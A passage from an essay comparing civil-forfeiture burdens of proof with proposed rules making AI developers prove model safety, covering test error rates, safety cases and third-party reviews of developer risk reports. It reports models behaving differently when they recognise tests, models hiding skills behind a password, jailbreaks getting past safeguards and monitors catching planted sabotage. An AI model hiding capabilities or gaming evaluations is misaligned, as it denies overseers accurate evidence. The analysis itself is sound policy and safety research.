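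Blocking those 116 models stops 18 dangerous ones along with 98 safe ones, which is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model is more than about 5.4 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Anyone who thinks it is more than 441 times as bad should also want to block the 884 models that passed, because 2 of them are dangerous. That person should prefer a halt on all releases to a testing regime that relies on a test this weak.

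Better evidence would help both sides. Suppose the flagged models take a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. About 16 dangerous models and 10 safe ones would fail both, so a model that failed both would be 62 percent likely to be dangerous. The government could then win even under the ordinary civil standard. The gain would be smaller if, as often happens, the two tests made the same mistakes.

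### Why a standard does not fix the ratio of mistakes

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (DeKay, 1996) explains that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on how well juries distinguish the guilty from the innocent and on how many defendants are guilty. Many people take Blackstone to mean that jurors should convict only if they are at least 91 percent sure, but that standard can produce any ratio of the two errors.

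The same is true of AI models. The table below keeps the 90 percent test and changes only the number of dangerous models in the thousand:

| Dangerous models per 1,000 | Chance of danger if flagged | Chance of danger if passed | Blocked at a 50 percent threshold | Blocked at a 1 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.02% | None | About 2 dangerous, 100 safe |
| 20 | 15.5% | 0.2% | None | 18 dangerous, 98 safe |
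| 200 | 69% | 2.7% | 180 dangerous, 80 safe | All 1,000 |

If 200 of the models are dangerous, the 1 percent threshold blocks all 800 safe ones, because even a model that passes the test has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous. If only 2 are dangerous, the same threshold blocks about 50 safe models for every dangerous one. Two people could therefore agree on the test, the threshold and the burden but disagree about whether the rule is sensible, because they guess differently about how many models are dangerous.

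### When developers file nothing

The placement of the burden starts to matter when evidence is missing. In the case with 20 dangerous models, suppose that 30 percent of developers file nothing. These developers have 300 of the models, 6 of which are dangerous, so their models are no riskier than the rest. The regulator has no test results for these models and cannot test them itself. The threshold is still 1 percent.

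| | Safe models kept out | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone files; either side has the burden | 98 | 2 |
| 30 percent file nothing; the developer has the burden | About 363 | About 1 |
| 30 percent file nothing; the government has the burden | About 69 | About 7 |

Of the 363 safe models, the test wrongly flags about 69, and the other 294 belong to developers who filed nothing. Putting the burden on developers therefore blocks 294 more safe models and 6 more dangerous ones, or 49 safe models for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile for someone who thinks a dangerous release is 99 times as bad as a wrongly blocked model, as a 1 percent threshold implies, but not for someone who thinks it is only 20 times as bad.

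The tradeoff also depends on which developers stay silent. If silent developers had 15 of the 20 dangerous models, the rule would keep out 285 safe models to stop those 15, or 19 for each dangerous one. If the developers of dangerous models had good lawyers and always filed, the rule would keep out only safe models.

When developers bear the burden of proof, a lenient standard can let a more dangerous model onto the market and keep a safer one off. If a developer has only to show that its model is more likely than not safe, a flagged model with a 15.5 percent chance of being dangerous goes on sale, while a model whose developer filed nothing does not, although its chance of being dangerous is only 2 percent.

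The government might argue that it has evidence against silent developers. It may know that 2 percent of all models are dangerous, which is above the 1 percent threshold. If a judge accepted that figure as proof, the government would win against every silent developer, and it would no longer matter who had the burden.

Philosophers of law have argued about this kind of proof for decades. In one well-known puzzle, a bus runs down a woman who cannot say which company it belonged to because she is colour-blind. One company owns 80 percent of the town's buses, so there is an 80 percent chance that it is responsible, but most people feel she should not win on that figure alone.

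The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests one objection to bare statistical evidence, which is that it is suspiciously thin, perhaps because the person suing did not look for anything better. That objection hurts the woman's case but helps the AI regulator's, because the developer has not supplied the better evidence. Another objection is that a bare statistic gives a company no reason to behave better, since the figure is the same whatever the company does. But a silent developer can answer the statistic by filing its tests.

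So the government's argument is stronger for AI models than for buses, but the government still has to choose the right group of models to count. Perhaps 2 percent of all frontier models are dangerous, but only 0.1 percent of those from this developer and 10 percent of those with similar skills in biology. The judge would have little basis for choosing among those figures.

### What forfeiture owners do

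In civil forfeiture, owners who stay silent lose their property, and far more than 30 percent of owners stay silent in most places that have figures. The Institute for Justice's *Policing for Profit*, published in March 2026, reports that a judge decided only 4 percent of the cases in an Indiana sample. The sample, detailed in the institute's *Indiana’s Poor Forfeiture Reporting Masks Weak Forfeiture Cases*, covers 415 randomly chosen cases from 2019 to 2023.

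Owners contested 140 of those cases and settled 121 of them, or just over 86 percent. In 258 other cases nobody came forward, and the government got all the property by default. Judges decided 18 cases, and prosecutors dropped the rest.

Contesting a forfeiture often costs more than the property is worth. The Institute estimates that a lawyer costs about $3,300 for a straightforward state-court case. The median cash forfeiture averages $1,678 across 24 states. In the Indiana sample, the median was $3,264 in contested cases and $1,263 in uncontested ones. Even the Indiana Attorney General's Office wrote, in a case over about $9,000, that it was "unlikely that even a litigant of significant means would hire counsel".

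Brian Moore did hire a lawyer. In 2021 DEA agents at Atlanta's airport took $8,500 that he was carrying to pay for a music video. Before a scheduled hearing, the government agreed to return the money, but by then his legal fees had reached $15,200, according to the Institute for Justice's *Why Owners Might Fail to Contest*. Federal law lets owners who win recover their fees, but the trial court refused to award Moore his, and an appeals court did not rule in his favour until August 2025.

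Police and prosecutors say many owners stay silent because they know the money came from crime, and some surely do. But if a lawyer costs twice as much as the owner could recover, an innocent owner and a guilty one have the same reason to give up. Silence over $1,263 is therefore weak evidence of guilt, though silence over $100,000 would be stronger evidence.

The settlements are hard to interpret too. In Indiana, 92 percent of them returned at least some of the property, and 58 percent of the cash settlements returned at least half. Unless only part of the money came from crime, splitting it is a mistake, because it either returns criminal proceeds to the owner or takes some of an innocent person's savings. The burden of proof still affects these deals, since both sides bargain with a trial in mind, but an owner who needs the cash for rent may accept a poor offer even with a strong case.

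The Institute is not a neutral source, since it represents owners in forfeiture cases. It says it has successfully litigated 29 of them and returned $21.8 million to owners (Menjou, 2026, *Policing For Profit—And Without Due Process*). Still, its Indiana figures seem more reliable than the official ones. Indiana prosecutors told legislators that owners had contested only six of more than 4,000 cases over the same period, but the Institute found that owners had contested 140 of the 415 cases it sampled.

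The samples in the Institute for Justice's *Most Owners Fail to Reach a Hearing* differ too much for exact comparisons between states. It gives contest rates of 10 percent in Oregon, 24 percent in Michigan and 34 percent in Indiana, but only the Indiana figure includes settlements. Arizona's figure counts cases, while those for several other states count items of property. The data for Arizona, Michigan and New Jersey leave out owners who won everything back, so their contest rates are probably too low. Default rates are above 70 percent in Kansas and South Dakota and above 60 percent in the Indiana sample. The figures consistently suggest that most owners do not contest forfeiture, but no one could apply these rates to AI developers.

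### Which developers would stay silent

A company with billions of dollars in revenue can more easily afford to make its case than an owner who has lost $1,678. Even if a safety filing costs $20 million, the company will pay it to sell a model that might earn a hundred times as much. Large developers would therefore rarely fail to file for their main models, and moving the burden of persuasion would change few results unless the evidence was balanced or too poor to support either side.

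But a developer weighs the cost of filing against what it expects to earn from that model. A large company might decide that a specialised model with few customers is not worth a filing, even if the model is safe. The same could be true of an old model that a few hospitals or researchers still depend on. The company would lose little by withdrawing such a model, but the people who use it might lose a lot.

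Developers who give their models away are more like forfeiture owners. A university group or small nonprofit may earn nothing from publishing a model that thousands of people use. If the group can't afford the filing, the public loses a useful model, and the failure to file doesn't show whether the model was dangerous. Most current proposals avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, though this also exempts those whose models are dangerous.

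Distance also contributes to defaults. More than 78 percent of the seizures on Kansas interstate highways were from people who lived in other states, and nearly 80 percent of those seizures ended in default. A foreign laboratory with few American customers might likewise decide that an American filing is not worth the effort. If the model's weights were already on the internet, the default would keep the model out of official use, but anyone could still download it.

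Inexperienced developers could also lose through mistakes in their paperwork. An earlier Institute for Justice study found that the government had rejected as deficient more than 20 percent of the forfeiture claims made between 1997 and 2015. It rejected about two-thirds of those because the owner had not signed and sworn the claim properly. A team of five engineers might not have lawyers to catch such a mistake, as a large AI company would.

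### How unsafe developers might keep themselves out

The example so far assumes that developers apply regardless of the rule, but the rule can affect who applies. Developers with unsafe models may not apply if they expect to fail, which would leave the regulator fewer dangerous models to find.

Singh and colleagues work out when a regulator can arrange this. In a simple version of their scheme, a developer pays a fee C to enter the market and then takes a test. If the model passes, the developer gets a licence worth R. The test assumes that the model breaks the rules until the evidence shows otherwise, which puts the burden on the developer. Let α be the chance that a model that breaks the rules passes anyway. Its developer can expect to gain α × R from applying, so it has no reason to apply if

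α ≤ C / R.

Suppose the licence is worth $1 billion and the test wrongly passes 10 percent of unsafe models. An unsafe developer's expected gain from the licence is $100 million, so a fee of $100 million would be enough to deter it. A safe developer has a 90 percent chance of passing and expects to gain $900 million, so it still applies. The fee must apply to each attempt. If attempts were free, an unsafe developer could submit ten versions of its model and have about a 65 percent chance that at least one would pass, assuming the test's mistakes were independent.

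Their finding about random mixtures, which rules out most checklists of separate pass marks, is part of a fuller proof that a rule can keep out exactly the providers that break it if and only if the failing systems form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that mixtures of failing systems also fail, and "closed" means roughly that a system exactly on the boundary counts as failing. A regulator whose rule does not meet this condition can treat all the mixtures as failures too, but it will then turn away some providers that comply.

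They tried the idea on software that sorts pictures of birds into land birds and water birds. One program relied heavily on the background, so it tended to classify any bird in front of a lake as a water bird. It could not earn back its entry fee of 15 units, while a program trained to rely less on the background reached the maximum licence value of 250. In a simulation of a fairness rule, some providers that barely complied stayed out of the market. Neither experiment is much like testing whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon.

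The scheme also depends on developers knowing whether they comply. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe will pay the fee and apply. This is a serious limit for frontier models, because their developers may not know about the worst dangers. The scheme also depends on providers acting rationally to maximise their expected gains, so it may not deter a reckless founder or a government that wants a powerful model for military reasons. Somebody still has to enforce the licence, because the scheme does not physically stop anyone from releasing a model.

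The fee could also favour rich companies. A safe developer whose model would earn only $100 million would not pay $100 million to enter, even if it were certain to pass. The regulator could charge smaller developers less, but it would have to estimate each licence's value, and developers would have good reason to understate it.

If the scheme worked perfectly, every unsafe developer would stay away, so every model that failed the test would be a safe one wrongly flagged. A judge who asked whether a flagged model was probably dangerous would have to say no and release it. Unsafe developers would then notice that failing did not matter and start to apply. To keep them away, the regulator would have to keep blocking models that it knew were probably safe.

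In *Burden of Proof* (2011), the law professor Louis Kaplow argues more broadly that the best standard of proof depends on how much harmful conduct it deters and how much harmless conduct it discourages. These effects have little to do with whether the person in court is more likely than not at fault. This is a good reason for legislators to set the standard in advance, with the effects on future developers in mind, rather than leave judges to choose it one model at a time.

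The legal costs of contesting a forfeiture do a poor job of separating innocent owners from guilty ones. They deter only the guilty if innocent owners have enough at stake to justify paying them, and many may not. An owner who must spend $3,300 to recover $1,678 will lose money even if a judge is certain to believe her. A drug dealer who has lost $25,000 and has a one in five chance of winning can expect to recover $5,000, so spending the same $3,300 to contest makes sense for the dealer.

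### Data that would settle the disagreement

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could measure. To find out how accurate the tests are, they could build some models with hidden dangers and others without, then give them to evaluators who don't know which are which. They would need to count false alarms on the safe models as well as missed dangers, because a test could catch every danger by flagging every model.

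The number of dangerous models is harder to measure, since a danger may not be discovered for years. A regulator could start by recording every serious incident and near miss, along with the number of models released, and retesting older models as its tests improved. If later tests found dangers in 5 of 1,000 models that had passed, the regulator would have a minimum figure.

An agency would also need to know which developers file nothing. It could ask developers who abandon a filing for their reasons, and pay to test a random sample of their models. If those models were as safe as the ones whose developers filed, the default would be keeping out mostly useful products. If they were much more dangerous, a default against developers who don't file would be easier to defend.

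A state could run a similar experiment in forfeiture by offering free lawyers to a random selection of owners. If those owners recovered their money far more often than the others, many of today's defaults are probably mistakes. The Institute's figures show how often owners lose by default, but not how many of those owners were innocent.

Surveys and sales figures could give a rough estimate of the harm from blocking a safe model. The two weeks in June when nobody could use Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would be a good period to study first. No experiment can measure the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened, so legislators would have to choose that figure themselves and defend it in public. They should also have someone outside the agency check its records against the original files. Indiana's legislators received official forfeiture reports every year, but the reports left out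 nearly all the contested cases.

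## What a developer can show about a model

Cristal Starling could have answered the government with receipts from her food cart, and an owner with a job might show a payslip. A payslip is good evidence because an employer wrote it before any dispute and it shows where the money came from. If AI developers have to prove that a model is safe, they will need evidence nearly as good.

Developers have records of some of their own past conduct, such as what they removed from the training data, who could copy the weights and which safeguards were running on a given day. Even these records can be wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

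A regulator mostly wants to know what the model could do for a stranger next year, and no record covers that. In a forfeiture case, an owner might show a payslip to explain seized cash. The closest equivalent for a developer used to be evidence that the model was incompetent, since a model that cannot write a working program is not going to hack into a power company. Developers lose that evidence as their models improve.

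A developer can hand over a large file of its own test results. For its September evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, the evaluator METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed one member of staff. METR also had access to the model for ten business days, with its reasoning visible, and ran a few tests of its own, but much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

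### How a safety case works

Somebody has to turn such a file into a reason to believe the model is safe. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot carry out this kind of cyberattack". The evidence might be test results, and the argument explains why those results support the claim. Developers usually split a large claim into smaller ones and support each separately.

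Many safety engineers also list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. Suppose an owner explains $8,000 in cash with a payslip for that amount. The police could rebut the claim by showing that an undercover officer had used those notes to buy drugs. Or they could undercut it by showing that the owner had already spent his wages on rent, so the payslip is genuine but doesn't explain the cash. Engineers add a third kind, doubts about the evidence itself, such as whether the payslip is forged. In a good safety case, the developer answers each defeater or admits that they can't.

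### A claim about biological weapons

Nobody could test the claim that a model does not give meaningful help in making a biological weapon, because the claim does not specify who gets the help or what they would have used otherwise. A better version is that someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience is not materially more likely to succeed with the model than with textbooks and a search engine.

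The developer can argue that the model contains too little information to help someone cause harm, even with its safeguards off. If that is untrue, the developer can argue that the safeguards keep users from getting the harmful information.

| Evidence | What it supports | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores badly on questions about laboratory work | It lacks the knowledge | The testers used poor prompts, or the model held back |
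| Novices with the model do no better in a trial than novices without it | Its knowledge is of little practical use | The trial was too small, or too short for them to learn to use the model |
| Filters block dangerous requests in testing | Users cannot reach what the model knows | Someone finds a jailbreak or steals the weights |

The argument from ignorance has become hard to make for the leading models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report*, an update written for governments, that by late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each added stronger safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. In a later reply, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic saw "concerning results" in its trials and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models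 for such weapons.

The developer's case then rests on the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers can get past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7 percent chance of working. A developer could then truthfully report that it blocked 93 percent of tries, even though half of the attackers who made ten tries got through. A developer that makes a claim about its safeguards therefore has to state how many tries the attacker gets.

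It is weaker still for a model whose weights are public. Some developers try to make such a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but researchers have reversed this by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples. Removing dangerous material before training seems to hold up better. A developer who does that is arguing that the model lacks the knowledge, and therefore needs the evidence in the first two rows of the table.

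### Finding a capability and ruling it out

A single success in testing proves that a model can be jailbroken or has a given capability, but a failure doesn't prove the opposite, because the testers may have written poor prompts or run out of time.

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 completed some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had completed. METR could not set an upper limit and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic.

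In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had cited another kind of evidence, a survey about its models' use inside the company, in arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", much as a court enters a default judgment against a party that doesn't respond.

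On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Some of that evidence existed only because the model was already on the market. An official deciding before the release would have had less evidence and, under a rule that counts missing evidence against the developer, a good reason to refuse.

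By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had "saturated", meaning its models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress. METR then got much wider access to the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

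More access did not remove the doubt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the private evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what it added up to. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have METR's conclusion but little of the evidence behind it. The usual argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence, but in this case the developer had it and still did not know the answer.

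### Behavior outside the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust while driving the cars.

AI models also often recognise tests without being programmed to. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use, whereas Volkswagen's cars performed better in tests.

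Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test was for changed the score a lot. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the score in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

This is mildly reassuring about everyday behavior, but it weakens the case for using test scores as proof. A score that depends on what the model infers the tester wants is a poor guide to how the model will behave with other people. The comparison also works only for situations common enough to count in real use, so it could not reveal whether a model would do something terrible once in ten million conversations.

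A new model has no record of real use to compare with its tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment as one of the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behavior. Developers can run a simulation before release, but it is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would with real users. They can also watch the model while their own staff use it, although that exposes the company to whatever danger the model poses.

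The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, is looking for a way to do without samples. According to Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, it aims to detect structure in a model as training adds it, and use that structure to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically. This could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail, much as an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will carry without driving lorries across it. Winer describes this as a hoped-for pipeline, and a developer filing a safety case today could not use it.

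### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains something close to a full safety case on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. One of its eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behavior without the company knowing.

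Anthropic supports that second claim with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to be adversarial, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their alignment. From each of these alone, it draws a conclusion of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely." Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are reasonably independent. Suppose three checks would each miss a badly misaligned model 20 percent of the time. All three will miss it less than 1 percent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 percent of the time if the same trick fools all of them.

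Anthropic lists some ways its own argument could fail. The models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognize tests more often than it believes, and their behavior might change suddenly as they get larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the case on METR's behalf in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on the company's internal version of the report, so it does not strongly confirm Anthropic's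 conclusion.

The effect of that verdict would depend on the standard of proof. METR's best guess would help Anthropic win if it had to show only that the risk was more likely than not to be low, but Anthropic would lose on the same evidence if it had to rule out misalignment with confidence.

METR's reason for agreeing also won't hold for long. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt at such a case, found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk in the models of summer 2025. By August 2026 the company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". A developer that relies on its model's limits has to make the case again for each stronger model, and at some point it will have to rely on safeguards and training instead.

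### Safety cases in older industries

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Safety cases are supposed to make a company think through the dangers of its own operations and give inspectors something definite to check.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been completed less than two years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have caught the fault. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open".

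Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that requiring people to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for evidence that it is, so she would have them look for ways it is unsafe. Listing defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, is a partial remedy, but the people listing them may still miss an important one.

AI adds its own difficulties. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers design an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover what a model can do after training it. If a company builds a product on somebody else's model, that model may change without notice, so the safety case describes a system that no longer exists. Lee and colleagues think better templates and continual updating can deal with much of this. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in November 2025, finding that few developers had adopted safety cases and that experts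 still disputed whether the method suits general-purpose AI. Anthropic's long reports since then show that a developer can write a safety case, but METR's reviews are a reason to doubt that it would satisfy a strict regulator.

### Proof as evidence to a stated standard

Supporters of affirmative safety reply that they mean the kind of proof a drug regulator demands, not certainty. A drug company normally decides which patients to study, how to measure success and which statistical test to use before it sees any results.

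The same method could work for the biological weapons claim. Suppose 80 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles one step in making a weapon, and half of them can use the model with its safeguards off. Four of the 40 with the model succeed, and two of the 40 without it. The difference is 5 percentage points, but with so few people, the model's true effect could plausibly be anything from lowering the success rate by about 6 points to raising it by about 16.

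If the model counts as safe unless the trial finds a statistically significant increase, it passes, because the increase could easily be luck. Drug researchers use a different test to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. They choose the largest difference they would accept, and the treatment passes only if the trial rules out anything larger. With a limit of 5 points, the model would fail this test, because the trial has not ruled out an increase of 16 points. The choice of test therefore determines who loses when the data are thin, as the burden of persuasion does in court. A developer would benefit from running a small trial under the first test but would need a large one under the second.

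A harmless model could pass, but the trial would need many participants. If 5 percent of novices succeed without help and the limit on the increase is 5 percentage points, a trial needs about 300 people in each group. A model that gives no help would then pass four times in five, and one that doubled the success rate would wrongly pass about one time in 40. But a 5-point limit is generous for anything to do with epidemics, and a 1-point limit would take about 7,400 people in each group. To turn the result into a yearly chance of catastrophe, officials would also have to estimate how many people would try and how many would manage the remaining steps, and nobody has good figures for either.

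So the reply correctly explains what "proof" should mean, but it depends on someone having stated a standard, and the published standards for AI are not precise enough. The state laws define a catastrophe without setting an acceptable probability of one. Wasil and colleagues suggest acceptable probabilities but don't specify a test for measuring them or a required level of confidence. Bengio and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk or for connecting a model's capabilities to it.

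Anthropic's thresholds are among the more developed, and METR could say only that it was "plausible" that the models had crossed one of them. The company also revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons before the August report. The new versions may well be better, but a developer that can revise its own thresholds does not really carry a burden of proof. Nathan Calvin of Encode has criticised Anthropic for dropping, in the third version of its safety policy, its commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility, according to Mowshowitz. A company can reasonably want flexibility in an internal policy, but a judge could not apply a standard with that flexibility.

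### A test that some models fail

Trying a test on models whose dangers are already known would measure the test's error rates. If the regulator fixed the pass mark in advance, it would also help settle whether developers can meet the burden. In the laboratory trial, an old, weak model should pass, while a model trained to give expert help with the harmless task should fail, as should a copy trained to hide that skill until a user gives a password. The test would be worthless if all three passed, and a law that relied on it would amount to a ban if all three failed. The regulator would have to repeat the trial as models improved, because a test that worked on one generation might not work on the next.

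Misalignment is harder to test for, because trials have no comparison group of users without the model, and the worst behavior may be too rare to see. Researchers are still finding out whether existing tests measure the right thing. In November the nonprofit Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI checking how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

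In the meantime, a law could require developers to prove something narrower. For example, a company could have an outside team plant 500 acts of sabotage in its systems, disguised as a model's ordinary work, and count how many the company's monitors catch. If the law required monitors to catch 95 percent, some companies would probably pass and others would fail. The result would not show what the model is inclined to do, and a clever model might find a method the team had not thought of. But the company could run the test before release, and an official could check the count.

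## Who gains from the decision: police budgets, regulators and paid evaluators

When Rochester's police took $8,040 from Cristal Starling, they stood to gain up to $6,432 of it, because the federal sharing programme can give a local agency up to 80 percent of the money it helps to seize. People who judge whether an AI model is safe may also have a stake in the answer. A regulator may depend on fees from the companies it reviews, and an evaluator may hope that a company will hire it again.

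These interests matter because they can influence whoever decides whether the evidence meets the burden of proof. An officer whose department profits from seizures may find weak evidence convincing, and so may an evaluator whose client wants a favorable result.

### How forfeited money reaches the police

Until 1984, the proceeds of federal forfeitures went into the government's general fund. The Comprehensive Crime Control Act of that year sent them to a new Assets Forfeiture Fund, which pays federal law enforcement agencies. Congress wanted to encourage those agencies to enforce the drug laws more vigorously, as Kelly (2021) explains in *Does Forfeiture Work*, a study for the Institute for Justice.

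The Act also created equitable sharing, which extended the reward to state and local police. In a joint operation, they work with a federal agency and receive a share that reflects their part in the investigation. In an adoption, they seize property on their own and ask a federal agency to take over the case, which it can do if the suspected crime also breaks federal law, as many drug crimes do. The local share can reach 80 percent, down from 90 percent in the early years. Police must spend the money on law enforcement, and it is supposed to supplement their normal budget.

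*Civil Asset Forfeiture, Crime, and Police Incentives* (Kantor, Kitchens and Pawlowski, 2017) reports that before 1984, state laws left most local agencies with none of the proceeds from forfeitures. Attorney General Richard Thornburgh called it "truly satisfying" that agents driving a forfeited car could now arrest a drug dealer, who could then serve time in a prison that forfeitures had paid for. Many states followed the federal example. By 2021, 44 states gave law enforcement a share of forfeitures under state law, and in many the share was 100 percent.

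The Institute for Justice counts at least $82 billion in forfeitures since 2000. More than $57 billion of that went to the federal government, according to its press release *Civil Forfeiture Keeps Raking in Billions of Dollars* (2026). In 2023 the federal government collected $4.5 billion, and 45 states collected nearly $300 million. Equitable sharing has returned more than $10 billion to state and local agencies since 2000.

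The totals overstate what police gained, because a few large fraud cases bring in much of the money in some years and part of it goes to victims. Nationally, shared money is a small fraction of police spending, but some departments rely on forfeitures for a fifth of their budgets. *To Serve and Collect* (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019) describes a 2002 case in Refugio, a small Texas town whose jurisdiction includes a highway, where an officer seized $2.8 million in a single stop. The department's forfeitures came to more than three times its annual budget, and its police chief was later sentenced to three years in prison for recklessly spending the money. The paper also quotes the police chief of Columbia, Missouri, who likened forfeiture money to "pennies from heaven".

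When Congress moved the main burden of proof to the government in 2000, it left these rewards in place. *Fighting Crime or Raising Revenue* (Kelly 2019) reports that the two main federal forfeiture funds took in $473 million in 2001 and $2 billion in 2017. Unusually large cases explain some of the growth, but the number of payments the Justice Department made to local agencies for joint operations also rose, from about 25,000 in 2000 to about 44,000 in 2016. Forfeiture remained worthwhile despite the new burden.

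### Whether the money changes police work

In *Finders Keepers*, Baicker and Jacobson (2004) studied how counties and their police respond to each other. They collected figures on seizures under state law in Arizona, California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, and combined them with data on federal seizures and county budgets from across the country.

Counties offset much of the money police seized by cutting police funding. For each extra dollar seized through the federal programme, the county cut its own funding for police the next year by about a dollar or a little more. Counties with larger deficits cut more. For each extra dollar seized under state law, the cut was only 25 to 40 cents, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no cut.

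Baicker and Jacobson found that police seized more when they could keep more of the proceeds. If a state's law gave police an extra 10 percentage points, they seized about 19 cents more per resident each year, plus another 9 cents in states where counties took less of the money back. Together, the two effects equal about a quarter of the average seized under state law, which was $1.14 per resident. Police who could keep more also made more drug arrests, and fewer of those were for selling drugs rather than possessing them. Baicker and Jacobson cite roadblocks in New York in the 1980s on the southbound side of a highway, where police expected buyers with cash, rather than the northbound side, where they expected drugs. However, state sharing rules did not change during the study, so other differences between the states could explain part of the result.

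Police can also choose whether to use state or federal law. *Civil asset forfeiture, equitable sharing, and policing for profit* (Holcomb, Kovandzic and Williams, 2011) examines the federal payments that 563 police and sheriffs' departments received from 2000 to 2004, which averaged 40 cents per resident a year. Departments received more federal money if their state's law gave them a smaller share of forfeited property, demanded stronger proof or made the government disprove an owner's innocence.

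The differences were small. Among departments that received payments, each step up a seven-step scale of the standard of proof was associated with about 2 cents more per resident. Each step toward the government on a three-step scale of who bears the innocent-owner burden was associated with about 4 cents more. The Institute for Justice paid for part of the study, but its staff had no role in the design or analysis. The study compares states at a single point in time, so it cannot prove that the laws caused the differences. But it suggests that a state that raises its burden of proof may send some cases to the federal government, where the burden is easier to meet.

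A change in federal policy provides better evidence. In January 2015 Attorney General Eric Holder stopped most federal adoptions of state and local seizures, and the number of cash seizures by the DEA fell by more than half. The change contributed to that fall, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's Oversight of Cash Seizure and Forfeiture Activities* (2017). Holder's order did not apply to joint operations, and Attorney General Jeff Sessions brought adoptions back in 2017.

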